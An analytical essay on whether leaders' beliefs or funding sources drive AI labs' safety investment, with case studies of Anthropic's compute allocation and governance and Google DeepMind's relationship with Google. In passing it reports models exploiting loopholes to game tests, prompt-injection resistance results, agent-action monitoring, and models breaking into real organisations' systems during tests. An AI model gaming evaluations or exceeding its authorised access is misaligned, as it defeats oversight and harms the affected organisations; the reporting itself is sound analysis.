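# Leaders' beliefs and funding sources as drivers of AI labs' safety investment

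## The two explanations and how safety investment is measured

AI labs are the companies that train large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They put most of their effort into making the models more capable, and some into making them less likely to cause serious harm. This safety work includes testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, training it to refuse such requests, looking inside it for signs of deception, and protecting its files from theft. Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power that a lab devotes to this work, and the revenue it gives up to do it.

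Some labs appear to invest far more in safety than others, and there are two competing explanations. The first is that leaders' beliefs drive the investment, because people who think AI could kill everyone will pay to prevent it. The second is that it depends on whether the money comes from a parent company's profits or from outside investors, and on what the people who provide it want in return. Who runs a lab matters a great deal if beliefs determine safety investment, but a new chief executive would change little if funding does. In that case, anyone who wants safer AI should look at ownership, or at laws that bind every owner.

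### What each explanation predicts

If leaders' beliefs drive safety investment, labs with like-minded leaders should have similar safety investment, even if their funding differs. If funding drives it instead, the similarity should be among labs with the same kind of funding, whatever their leaders believe.

Anthropic uses the belief explanation for its own safety investment. In its reply to the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it tied its safety teams to its "mission and origin as a safety research lab", though a company has obvious reasons to describe itself that way. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, offered more independent support at the end of 2024. It noted that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction, while the chiefs of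 most of the largest technology companies dismissed the idea or avoided it. The journalist reasoned that if such warnings were merely good for business, the richest companies in the industry would have been repeating them. An employee of one leading lab also told the journalist that the founders' concern was usually genuine. This is decent evidence that the beliefs are real, but it doesn't show whether they affect how much the labs spend on safety.

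The funding explanation has a modest version and a strong one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues for the modest version, that business incentives increasingly shape what the leading companies study and steer them away from harms in products already on the market. Only 4% of the corporate papers in its sample dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, but the figure for universities was only 6%. Academics have no product to protect, so something besides profit must be holding this research back. A plausible cause is the lack of access to company data, which the paper also documents.

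The strong version starts from the price of computing power. Only giant technology companies and very large investors can pay for the chips a lab needs to stay at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable models. These backers have to justify the expense to their own shareholders, so they will not willingly pay for a model that the lab might then refuse to release on grounds of conscience. They can object by withholding chips or money, or by hiring the research team away. If a lab's founders resist, a more compliant lab takes its place. On this argument, every lab left at the frontier ends up chasing profit, whatever its founders wanted. OpenAI's leaders have used part of this argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, in December 2024 they described a plan to release the for-profit company from its nonprofit's control as necessary to secure more investment.

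A lab that chases profit wouldn't necessarily neglect safety, though. Customers pay for models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so a lab that cared only about profit would still fund a fair amount of safety research, up to the point where more research brought no commercial benefit. The strong version of the funding explanation also doesn't explain differences between labs well, because under it, all labs face the same pressure. It predicts that the cautious labs will come to look like the rest as costs climb.

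The funding explanation also doesn't specify by itself which kind of funding is better for safety. A rich parent company could afford research that never pays for itself, or it could treat the lab as a product department. Outside investors could demand growth above all else, or they may have invested because they liked the founders' caution. The explanation predicts that labs with similar funding will invest similarly in safety, but we have to look at the cases to learn which kind of funding leads to more investment.

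Leaders' beliefs and labs' funding overlap. The Obsolete Newsletter described a pattern in which worried leaders are mostly at young labs that need outside money, and unworried ones are mostly at companies that already make plenty. A simple comparison of those groups cannot separate the effects of belief and funding. The labs that break the pattern are more informative. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the lab is part of one of the world's most profitable companies. Mistral, a French lab, raises money from investors, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". OpenAI is also useful because its funding changed while Sam Altman stayed in charge. Eight labs are far too few for statistical analysis, so any conclusion has to rest on comparisons like these.

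### Owners, investors and what leaders really think

A parent-funded lab runs on the profits of the company that owns it. It doesn't need to attract outside investors, but the parent sets its budget and can redirect its work. A venture-funded lab is an independent company funded by private investors who expect a return on their shares. Most young companies disappoint, so these investors look for a few that will multiply in value. They make their money when one of these companies is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Public shares, which anyone can buy once a company lists, are a third source of money. A listed company has to publish regular accounts, and its shareholders can sell on any trading day, so bad news affects the share price at once.

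Labs move between these categories, so it makes sense to classify each decision by how the lab was funded at the time. SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and went public in June. Anthropic was venture-funded until it went public on 19 November 2026.

The source of a lab's money matters less than the control rights that come with it, which are the votes and appointment powers that decide who can overrule or remove the lab's leaders. These rights need not be proportional to investment. A founder can sell most of a company and keep a majority of the votes by holding a class of shares that carries extra votes, and an investor with billions at stake may have no seat on the board. Some labs also change the board's duties. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance a stated public purpose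 against shareholders' returns. The directors don't have to put the purpose first, which leaves them a lot of latitude. A cautious board can justify giving up some profit, and a less cautious one can decide that the balance favours shareholders.

Control rights in turn largely determine a leader's discretion, meaning how far the leader can act on personal views without being overruled by owners, boards, investors or rivals. Discretion connects the two explanations because a leader's worry about AI changes nothing without it, while a leader who has plenty of it but is not worried can ignore safety however patient the investors are. Beliefs can also shape the funding arrangements, since a founder who fears AI may choose investors and draft a charter with that fear in mind.

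A leader's stated belief, meaning what he or she says about AI risk in public, also needs to be interpreted with care. The Obsolete Newsletter reported that founders' public tone became more optimistic as their companies grew. The journalist attributed this to pressure from investors, lawyers, regulators and, at DeepMind, superiors at Google, but allowed that the founders may simply have changed their minds. If money can change what leaders say, then comparing labs by their leaders' speeches mixes some of the effect of funding into the measure of belief.

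Revealed belief, the view of AI risk implied by a leader's decisions to give something up, partly avoids this problem. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Giving up a contract is better evidence of conviction than giving a speech, but it is not proof, because a refusal can also please customers or keep staff from leaving. The decision used to infer a leader's belief must also be separate from the safety investment that the belief is supposed to explain, or the explanation is circular.

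### Measuring safety investment

Suppose one company spends 2% of a 50-billion-dollar budget on safety and another spends 10% of a 10-billion-dollar budget. Both spend one billion dollars, but the safety share, which is safety investment as a fraction of a stated total, is five times as high at the smaller company. The share is the better guide to priorities, and so to what leaders or owners want, while the absolute amount better indicates how much research can get done. A parent-funded lab can easily spend a large amount on safety that is still a small share of the total.

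In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If the two budgets above were all research, a third would be about 16.7 billion dollars at the larger company and 3.3 billion at the smaller one, and both would fall far short. However, the recommendation applies only to research budgets, which are smaller than a company's total costs. It reflects what a group of prominent researchers think the risk warrants, and they do not claim that spending less than a third leads to disaster.

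Labs disclose too little for anyone to measure their safety investment properly. Spending would be the natural measure, but the sums that labs make public are mostly gifts to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year to external safety researchers, and a $7.5 million commitment from OpenAI to a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created. Neither figure covers spending inside the company. Even with full accounts, people would disagree about what to include, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests is both a safety measure and a product feature.

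Staff numbers are also hard to get. In its survey, the institute asked companies for the approximate number of technical employees on each safety team, counting each person once and separating immediate product safety from longer-term research. Only one of the five companies that replied gave a number. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, reported "10+" people, all working on product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or their leaders but gave no headcount. A headcount would also not show how much computing power a team gets or whether anyone has to follow its advice.

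Computing power may be the resource that best shows how much a lab invests in safety, because every team wants more of it. But a percentage is hard to interpret unless the total is known. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%, for example, covered only the computing power it had secured by then. Labs can also use a lot of computing power for safety after release, by running monitoring models alongside the main one, and they may record this as a cost of serving customers.

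The base is getting harder to determine. University researchers compile a Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers added new criteria and companies between the two editions, so part of the fall may result from those changes. But the computing power behind each model is among the things companies disclose least.

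Published research has the advantage that anyone can count it. Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 383 came from five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used a language model to help sort the papers and gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. The counts depend heavily on which sources are searched. The public database they used contained no Anthropic papers, so they gathered those from the company's website, and did the same for OpenAI. They did not do this for Meta, so they probably undercount its output. Counting papers also misses research that a lab does not publish, and they cite evidence that companies now keep more of their findings internal. A lab that published less could therefore appear to have cut its safety research even if it had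 doubled it.

The remaining measure is forgone revenue, especially from delayed releases. A lab that holds back a finished model gives up sales and perhaps its lead over rivals, so delay is hard to fake. It is also hard to interpret, because outsiders rarely know when the model would otherwise have come out, and a lab short of chips can say it was being careful. Labs also don't choose every delay. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026, and Anthropic should not get credit for that interruption.

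A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. Some frameworks included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the safeguards were not ready. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided such commitments, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Two of these labs were venture-funded at the time and two were parent-funded, and their leaders differ widely in what they say about risk. This pattern is roughly what the argument from computing costs predicts.

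Another approach is to test the models instead of measuring investment. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that does this, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its results. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. Another of the company's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes to score well on 62.8% of the tasks designed to detect such cheating, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A lab's ranking can therefore vary widely depending on the model and the test. These results matter a lot to users, but they are a poor guide to how much a lab invests in safety, because good behaviour also depends on skill and on which model the testers chose.

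### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison available. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces it periodically by having an expert panel grade AI companies' safety practices. The index's fourth edition, Summer 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

The institute's staff gathered company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven reviewers then gave the companies letter grades in each domain, though not every reviewer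 graded every domain. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers could choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

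| Company | Overall score | Grade, Summer 2026 | Grade, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The numeric scores are a better guide than the letter grades because the institute prints OpenAI's grade as a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score is just below 2.3, where a C+ begins. The index omits Safe Superintelligence, a lab with large funding and no product.

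These scores are an imperfect measure of safety investment, which the two explanations try to account for. They are based mainly on practices and disclosure, and only slightly on spending. The institute concedes that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. A lab that spent heavily on safety but published nothing would get much the same grades as a lab that did nothing.

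A second weakness is that the score partly measures both supposed causes. One of the four governance indicators covers whether a company's legal structure and ownership let it put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. On the grading sheet, Anthropic and OpenAI have long entries about their trusts, foundations and public purposes, while Google DeepMind's entire entry is "For-profit company (part of Google)". A lab funded by a parent company therefore starts behind on this indicator, however much it spends on safety. One of the ten information-sharing indicators covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders talk about catastrophic risk. Mensch's scepticism counts directly against Mistral on that indicator, so a correlation between sceptical leaders and low scores would partly result from how the score is built.

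If the reviewers had weighted all indicators within a domain equally, the two indicators would make up about 6% of the overall score, too little to produce the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. But the reviewers were free to weight them more heavily, and each reviewer saw the complete evidence, so their impression of a company's leaders could have influenced their other grades. The risk assessment domain is less exposed to this influence because it covers tests that companies have actually run. Anthropic leads the overall table, but in this domain it received a C+, the same grade as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

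One finding in the index bears directly on the belief explanation. The Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI express a stronger commitment to safety in public than their companies show in their commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The reviewers contrasted the public messages of Google DeepMind's Hassabis with the political behaviour of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They noted that Musk had personally supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while xAI stayed silent on most policy questions. They also cited OpenAI's shifting positions on state laws and its connection with Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes what it regards as burdensome AI regulation. OpenAI says that it does not fund such groups directly,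 although its co-founder Greg Brockman helped to found this one.

The three gaps may not have the same cause. Hassabis may be sincere but unable to change what Google does in politics, in which case the gap is evidence for the influence of funding and control. Musk runs xAI, so that excuse applies much less to him. The institute's summary also omits Anthropic, although its own grading sheet describes a similar gap: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has sharpened his public warnings while the company has weakened its unilateral safety commitments.

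## Anthropic, founded over safety and funded by investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks like the best case for the belief explanation. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and most of them had worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Dario Amodei led the group and became chief executive. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, quotes his explanation that they left because they held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that this would not be enough without alignment, meaning work to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend.

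The founders' belief about computing power shaped the company's funding. If they had only feared AI, they could have set up a research institute funded by donations. But they also expected the largest models to matter most, and studying safety on models of that size costs billions of dollars, so they turned to investors. Some critics think this was the original mistake, because people who had built GPT-3 and then started a rival company were speeding up a race they said they feared.

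### The first investors

Much of the early money came from people who shared the founders' worry about AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, led the first major round, which valued the company at $550 million before the new money, according to EA Crux Project's *Anthropic*, an unsigned wiki page. Tallinn has spent years funding work on extinction risks. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first. This is a potential conflict of interest, although outsiders set the grades. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety research through his philanthropy, also invested early.

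Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next funding round. He was then a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and considers AI one of the gravest threats. FTX came to own about 8% of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on the investment platform Augment.

In these rounds, the founders' view of AI attracted investors who already shared it, a distinction lost if Anthropic is classified as simply "venture-funded" in 2022. The same view led to the company's early caution, so the funding does not explain that caution.

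FTX collapsed in late 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment. The estate had to recover money for FTX's creditors, so it had no reason to consider the buyers' views on AI risk. Founders can choose their first investors but have much less say over who owns the shares later. Anthropic also came to need more money than the small circle of rich people who worry about extinction could provide.

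### Amazon, Google and the stock market

Amazon and Google became Anthropic's main backers. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it only if Anthropic reaches agreed milestones, according to Augment. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, so part of the money flows back to them. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reported from Anthropic's draft prospectus for potential shareholders that the company plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses all of the capacity.

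An investor that also supplies a lab's chips has influence that does not depend on votes. Google and Amazon are the backers best placed to withhold computing power from Anthropic, which is the threat described in the strong version of the funding explanation. Long contracts presumably limit this threat because they bind the suppliers too. They also commit Anthropic to large payments, which it can keep making only by selling a lot of AI.

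Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft for a stock-market listing, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It sold the shares at $83 each and they opened at $111.50, according to the Hindustan Times. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic received about $79.4 billion. At the sale price, the company was worth around $1.5 trillion, so the new shareholders bought only about 5% of it.

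Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The first day's trading showed no obvious sign of a discount. However, a first-day jump only measures the gap between the market price and the price set by the company and its bankers, so it can't show what the shares would have fetched without the public purpose.

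By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. The proceeds of its listing bring its holdings to roughly $211 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* put its cloud commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year if the payments are even. At that rate, the $211 billion would cover more than three years of computing power without Anthropic selling anything, excluding salaries and other costs. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments, which would shorten this to about two years.

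Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for several months if its leaders thought the danger justified it. Fear of falling behind or a wish to keep the share price up could explain a decision to release quickly in late 2026, but a shortage of cash cannot.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 that called on the AI industry to slow down. Five days later, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research the company's own models carry out, how well it oversees them, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic chose the last measure partly because it considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

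From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Few labs have published this kind of figure. The 20% that OpenAI announced in 2023 was a pledge about future use.

The company gave a second figure, 12%, which journalists have interpreted in two ways. Aditya Soni of Reuters took it as safety's share of the computing power used for research that AI carries out itself, as did Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reported that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research computing, which would not be a measure of safety work.

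The Reuters reading is very probably correct. Shirin Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that safety received 6 to 12% depending on the type of research, which only makes sense if both numbers are safety shares. Safety's share of the remaining research, where AI plays a smaller part, was therefore below 6%.

A likely reason for the gap is that the largest jobs in any lab are training runs for new models. These runs count as capability work and use enormous numbers of chips, so they lower safety's share of the total. They would lower its share of the AI-driven part much less if people, rather than AI agents, launch most of them. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo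 de desarrollo* (2026).

Some critics would give the company no credit for the 12%. They argue that a superhuman system would not obediently do safety research for its makers, and that a less capable system could not solve the problem. This argument leaves out systems in between, which could run experiments faster than people but still be unable to escape their control. Such systems might do a lot of useful work. The 12% figure does not show how long that period would last, which is a serious question.

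Anthropic describes its estimates as conservative because, as Soni reports, it counts computing power as capability when that power advances safety and capability equally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which labs would count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety. A project that is mostly about safety but makes the model slightly more useful would count as safety under Anthropic's rule and as capability under the stricter one. The 6% would therefore shrink under the stricter rule, perhaps by a lot, because research that makes a model more reliable tends to make it easier to sell.

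A single week is also a small sample. If Anthropic was running a large training job that week, safety's share would look unusually low, and a gap between training jobs would make it look high without anyone doing more safety work. The company also chose the week, wrote the definitions and did the counting. It has said that it will publish such figures regularly, which would help with the small sample but not with the company's control over the measurement. Measuring computing power also leaves out safety research that depends mainly on people thinking, as Business Today notes.

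Anthropic's 6% would have to rise more than fivefold to reach the one-third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues recommended. A budget includes salaries, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but salaries are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Safety's share of all computing power

Anthropic uses many of its chips to answer customers' requests rather than for research, so to turn 6% of research computing into a share of its total computing, we have to assume how the total divides. Dean and Larsen give an example of a lab under no pressure to slow down, which uses 68% of its computing power for research, 21% for customers, and 4% for programs that check for misuse, and leaves 7% idle. These figures are illustrative and are not Anthropic's data.

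In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You estimates the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table rounds that sum up and combines it with three assumptions about research. It also assumes that the July week was typical of the quarter and that an hour of computing costs the same whatever it is used for.

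| Assumed share of computing used for research | Safety's share of all computing | Safety computing per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | $300 million |
| 68% | 4.1% | $410 million |
| 80% | 4.8% | $480 million |

Safety research probably took between 3% and 5% of Anthropic's computing power, at a cost of well over a billion dollars a year. That would be more than twice the company's entire computing bill for 2023, which was $433 million according to You's analysis. As a measure of priorities, though, the share is modest for a company whose founders left their previous employer over safety.

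Safety's share of computing also depends on whether monitoring counts as safety work. Anthropic runs about 30,000 AI agents on research and engineering at any one time, and a monitoring program screens each action before the agent takes it. In August it blocked about one action in 47,000. Adding the 4% for misuse checks from Dean and Larsen's example would roughly double safety's share, to about 8%. Nearly all of that extra computing protects products that customers pay for.

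Anthropic would have to take chips from either customers or capability research to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled this choice for a lab whose regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early on reduces this to 51% in the baseline case. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

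These percentages depend on the model's assumption about how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, which nobody has measured. Gan also used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the simulation code. But the result is awkward for a listed company, because taking chips from customers reduces sales in the same quarter, which shareholders will see in the accounts, while taking them from capability research has no visible effect until a rival's model turns out to be better.

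### Who can overrule whom

Investors supplied nearly all of Anthropic's money but have very little formal power over the company. It has five classes of shares, which Mowshowitz describes in a close reading of the prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders | Ordinary votes |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | None, until the holder sells and the shares become Class A |
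| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors, but has no vote on most other matters |
| F | The founders, who hold a single share together | 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
| E | Employees | Votes on special matters only |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues, so the founders would win an ordinary vote even against someone who had bought every share on the market. Google and Amazon have no votes.

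The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the founders. Its five members have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects most of the board, and the directors it elects could in principle replace Amodei. But the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The trust will gain power later, because the Class F share eventually expires and the trust takes charge once enough founders have left.

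Employees' votes come almost entirely from shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most say to people who have promised to give their wealth away, and presumably favours early staff who joined for the mission. These employees still have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price means more money for the causes they support, some of which may be in AI safety.

The trust may not be much of a safety body either. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles a good-governance board more than a group that would stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's appointment of Ben Bernanke as a trustee fits that description. He chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and knows a great deal about institutions under stress, but he is not an AI researcher.

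The founders therefore have unusually wide discretion, which they secured by designing the company with these dangers in mind. Investors can't vote them out, so when Anthropic chooses speed over caution, its leaders can't say that shareholders forced them to. The remaining pressures are competition, the cloud contracts, and the founders' and employees' financial interest in a company worth over a trillion dollars.

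### Where Anthropic chose speed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its unconditional commitment to pause development. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Other labs have weakened similar promises, but Anthropic had built its reputation on this one.

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. The Decoder reports that the company would be willing to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that it wants the world to have that option. Someone who sincerely fears AI could hold this view, but so could someone who wants a respectable reason to keep selling, since rivals are unlikely to agree soon. The policy change therefore doesn't reveal much about what the founders believe, but it does show that their beliefs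 were not enough to make the company keep a difficult promise when competition made it more difficult.

The prospectus raises a similar doubt. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models build better models, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the document and plays down its willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus has to persuade people to buy shares, and this one does include a long list of dangers, among them blackmail by uncontrolled models. But Amodei was warning the public about the same process of AI building AI and citing it as a reason to slow down. Investors and the public heard the same facts with a different emphasis, as one would expect if money influences what leaders say.

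At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

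Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

### Where Anthropic accepted a cost

The METR study also counts in the company's favour. Anthropic let outsiders see scores for unreleased models and publish an unflattering conclusion two weeks before its shares went on sale. But it blacked out much of the report, including the analysis of what might slow progress. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other labs how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent readers from checking the part that matters most for predicting how fast the risk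 will grow.

Anthropic gave up more in summer 2026, when it halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. Losing weeks of training is a serious setback in a race this close. However, the company had disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. A lab with no particular fear of extinction might also have paused after that, to avoid lawsuits and reassure customers. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's leaders' beliefs than they would have been before the break-ins.

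Anthropic's offer to embed independent evaluators is harder to explain by profit. The company plans to bring in people from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as the share of computing power that goes to safety. This would cost little money, but the company would lose some control over what the public learns about it, and bad news now moves its share price. Anthropic offered to accept that risk of embarrassment without waiting for its rivals. Slowing down would threaten its place at the frontier, and it will do that only if the whole industry does too.

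Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking bold stands "at substantial cost" and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. He is more critical of the company's politics. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than no federal law.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to the Hindustan Times. He argued that the money from the listing made this easier, and the company's cash reserves support that argument. But his pledge is unconditional, while the February policy makes a pause depend on competitors. Under the policy, Anthropic could go ahead with a finished model it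 had doubts about if a rival were level with it, which would break the pledge.

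## Google DeepMind, a safety-minded lab inside a profitable parent

Anthropic's founders raised money from investors and kept a majority of the votes. DeepMind's founders had many of the same fears about AI, but they sold the whole company to Google in 2014. Google DeepMind is therefore a good test of how much leaders who worry about AI can do for safety when they have plenty of money but no control rights.

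Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, and Legg is its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can.

### What the founders and Google's chief executive have said

Legg and Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, joined Hassabis in signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Hassabis has said that the world should take AI risk as seriously as climate change and respond to it faster, compared AI to nuclear energy, and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Legg has argued that governments can and should regulate such a powerful technology. Hassabis has also said that he would support a pause in frontier development, although the institute notes that every lab's offer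 to pause depends on competitors in several countries stopping too.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent company Alphabet, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). A year later in New Delhi he was more guarded, saying that the best outcomes were "neither guaranteed nor automatic", as The Statesman's *'Best outcomes of AI are not guaranteed'* (2026) reported. He was addressing governments that he hoped would welcome AI, and neither remark rules out that he also worries about losing control of it. But the Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and that Google's leaders do not.

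When Pichai and the lab head disagree, Pichai's view counts for more because he controls the budget. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are above him because their special shares carry a majority of Alphabet's votes. The head of a parent-funded lab can choose which risks to study, whom to hire and how to divide the money, but not how much money there is or how long the parent will wait for a product. The lab head can fund a lot of safety research while the parent is doing well, but delaying a release is much harder because it costs the parent sales.

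### What the founders gave up for Google's money

Until 2014 DeepMind depended on private investors. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, later led Anthropic's first major funding round, so at least some of DeepMind's early money also came from people worried about extinction. Google then bought the company for a reported $650 million. The founders no longer had to raise money and gained access to far more computing power than a startup could afford, but they gave up the final say over what they built. They had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but DeepMind declined to reveal its members, so outsiders could not tell whether it restrained anyone.

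The founders later negotiated with Google for more independence. Their proposals included spinning off part of DeepMind, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Another idea was to adopt a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

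Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told his staff that an ethics board would review the lab's research and its uses, and that most of its members would be senior Google executives. They would be working for the company they were supposed to restrain, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

These negotiations are some of the better evidence of what the founders really believed, because asking an owner to give up control is risky. The founders may also have wanted independence for ordinary reasons, such as freedom from Google's product teams. When the talks failed, Hassabis and Legg stayed and kept Google's money and chips on Google's terms.

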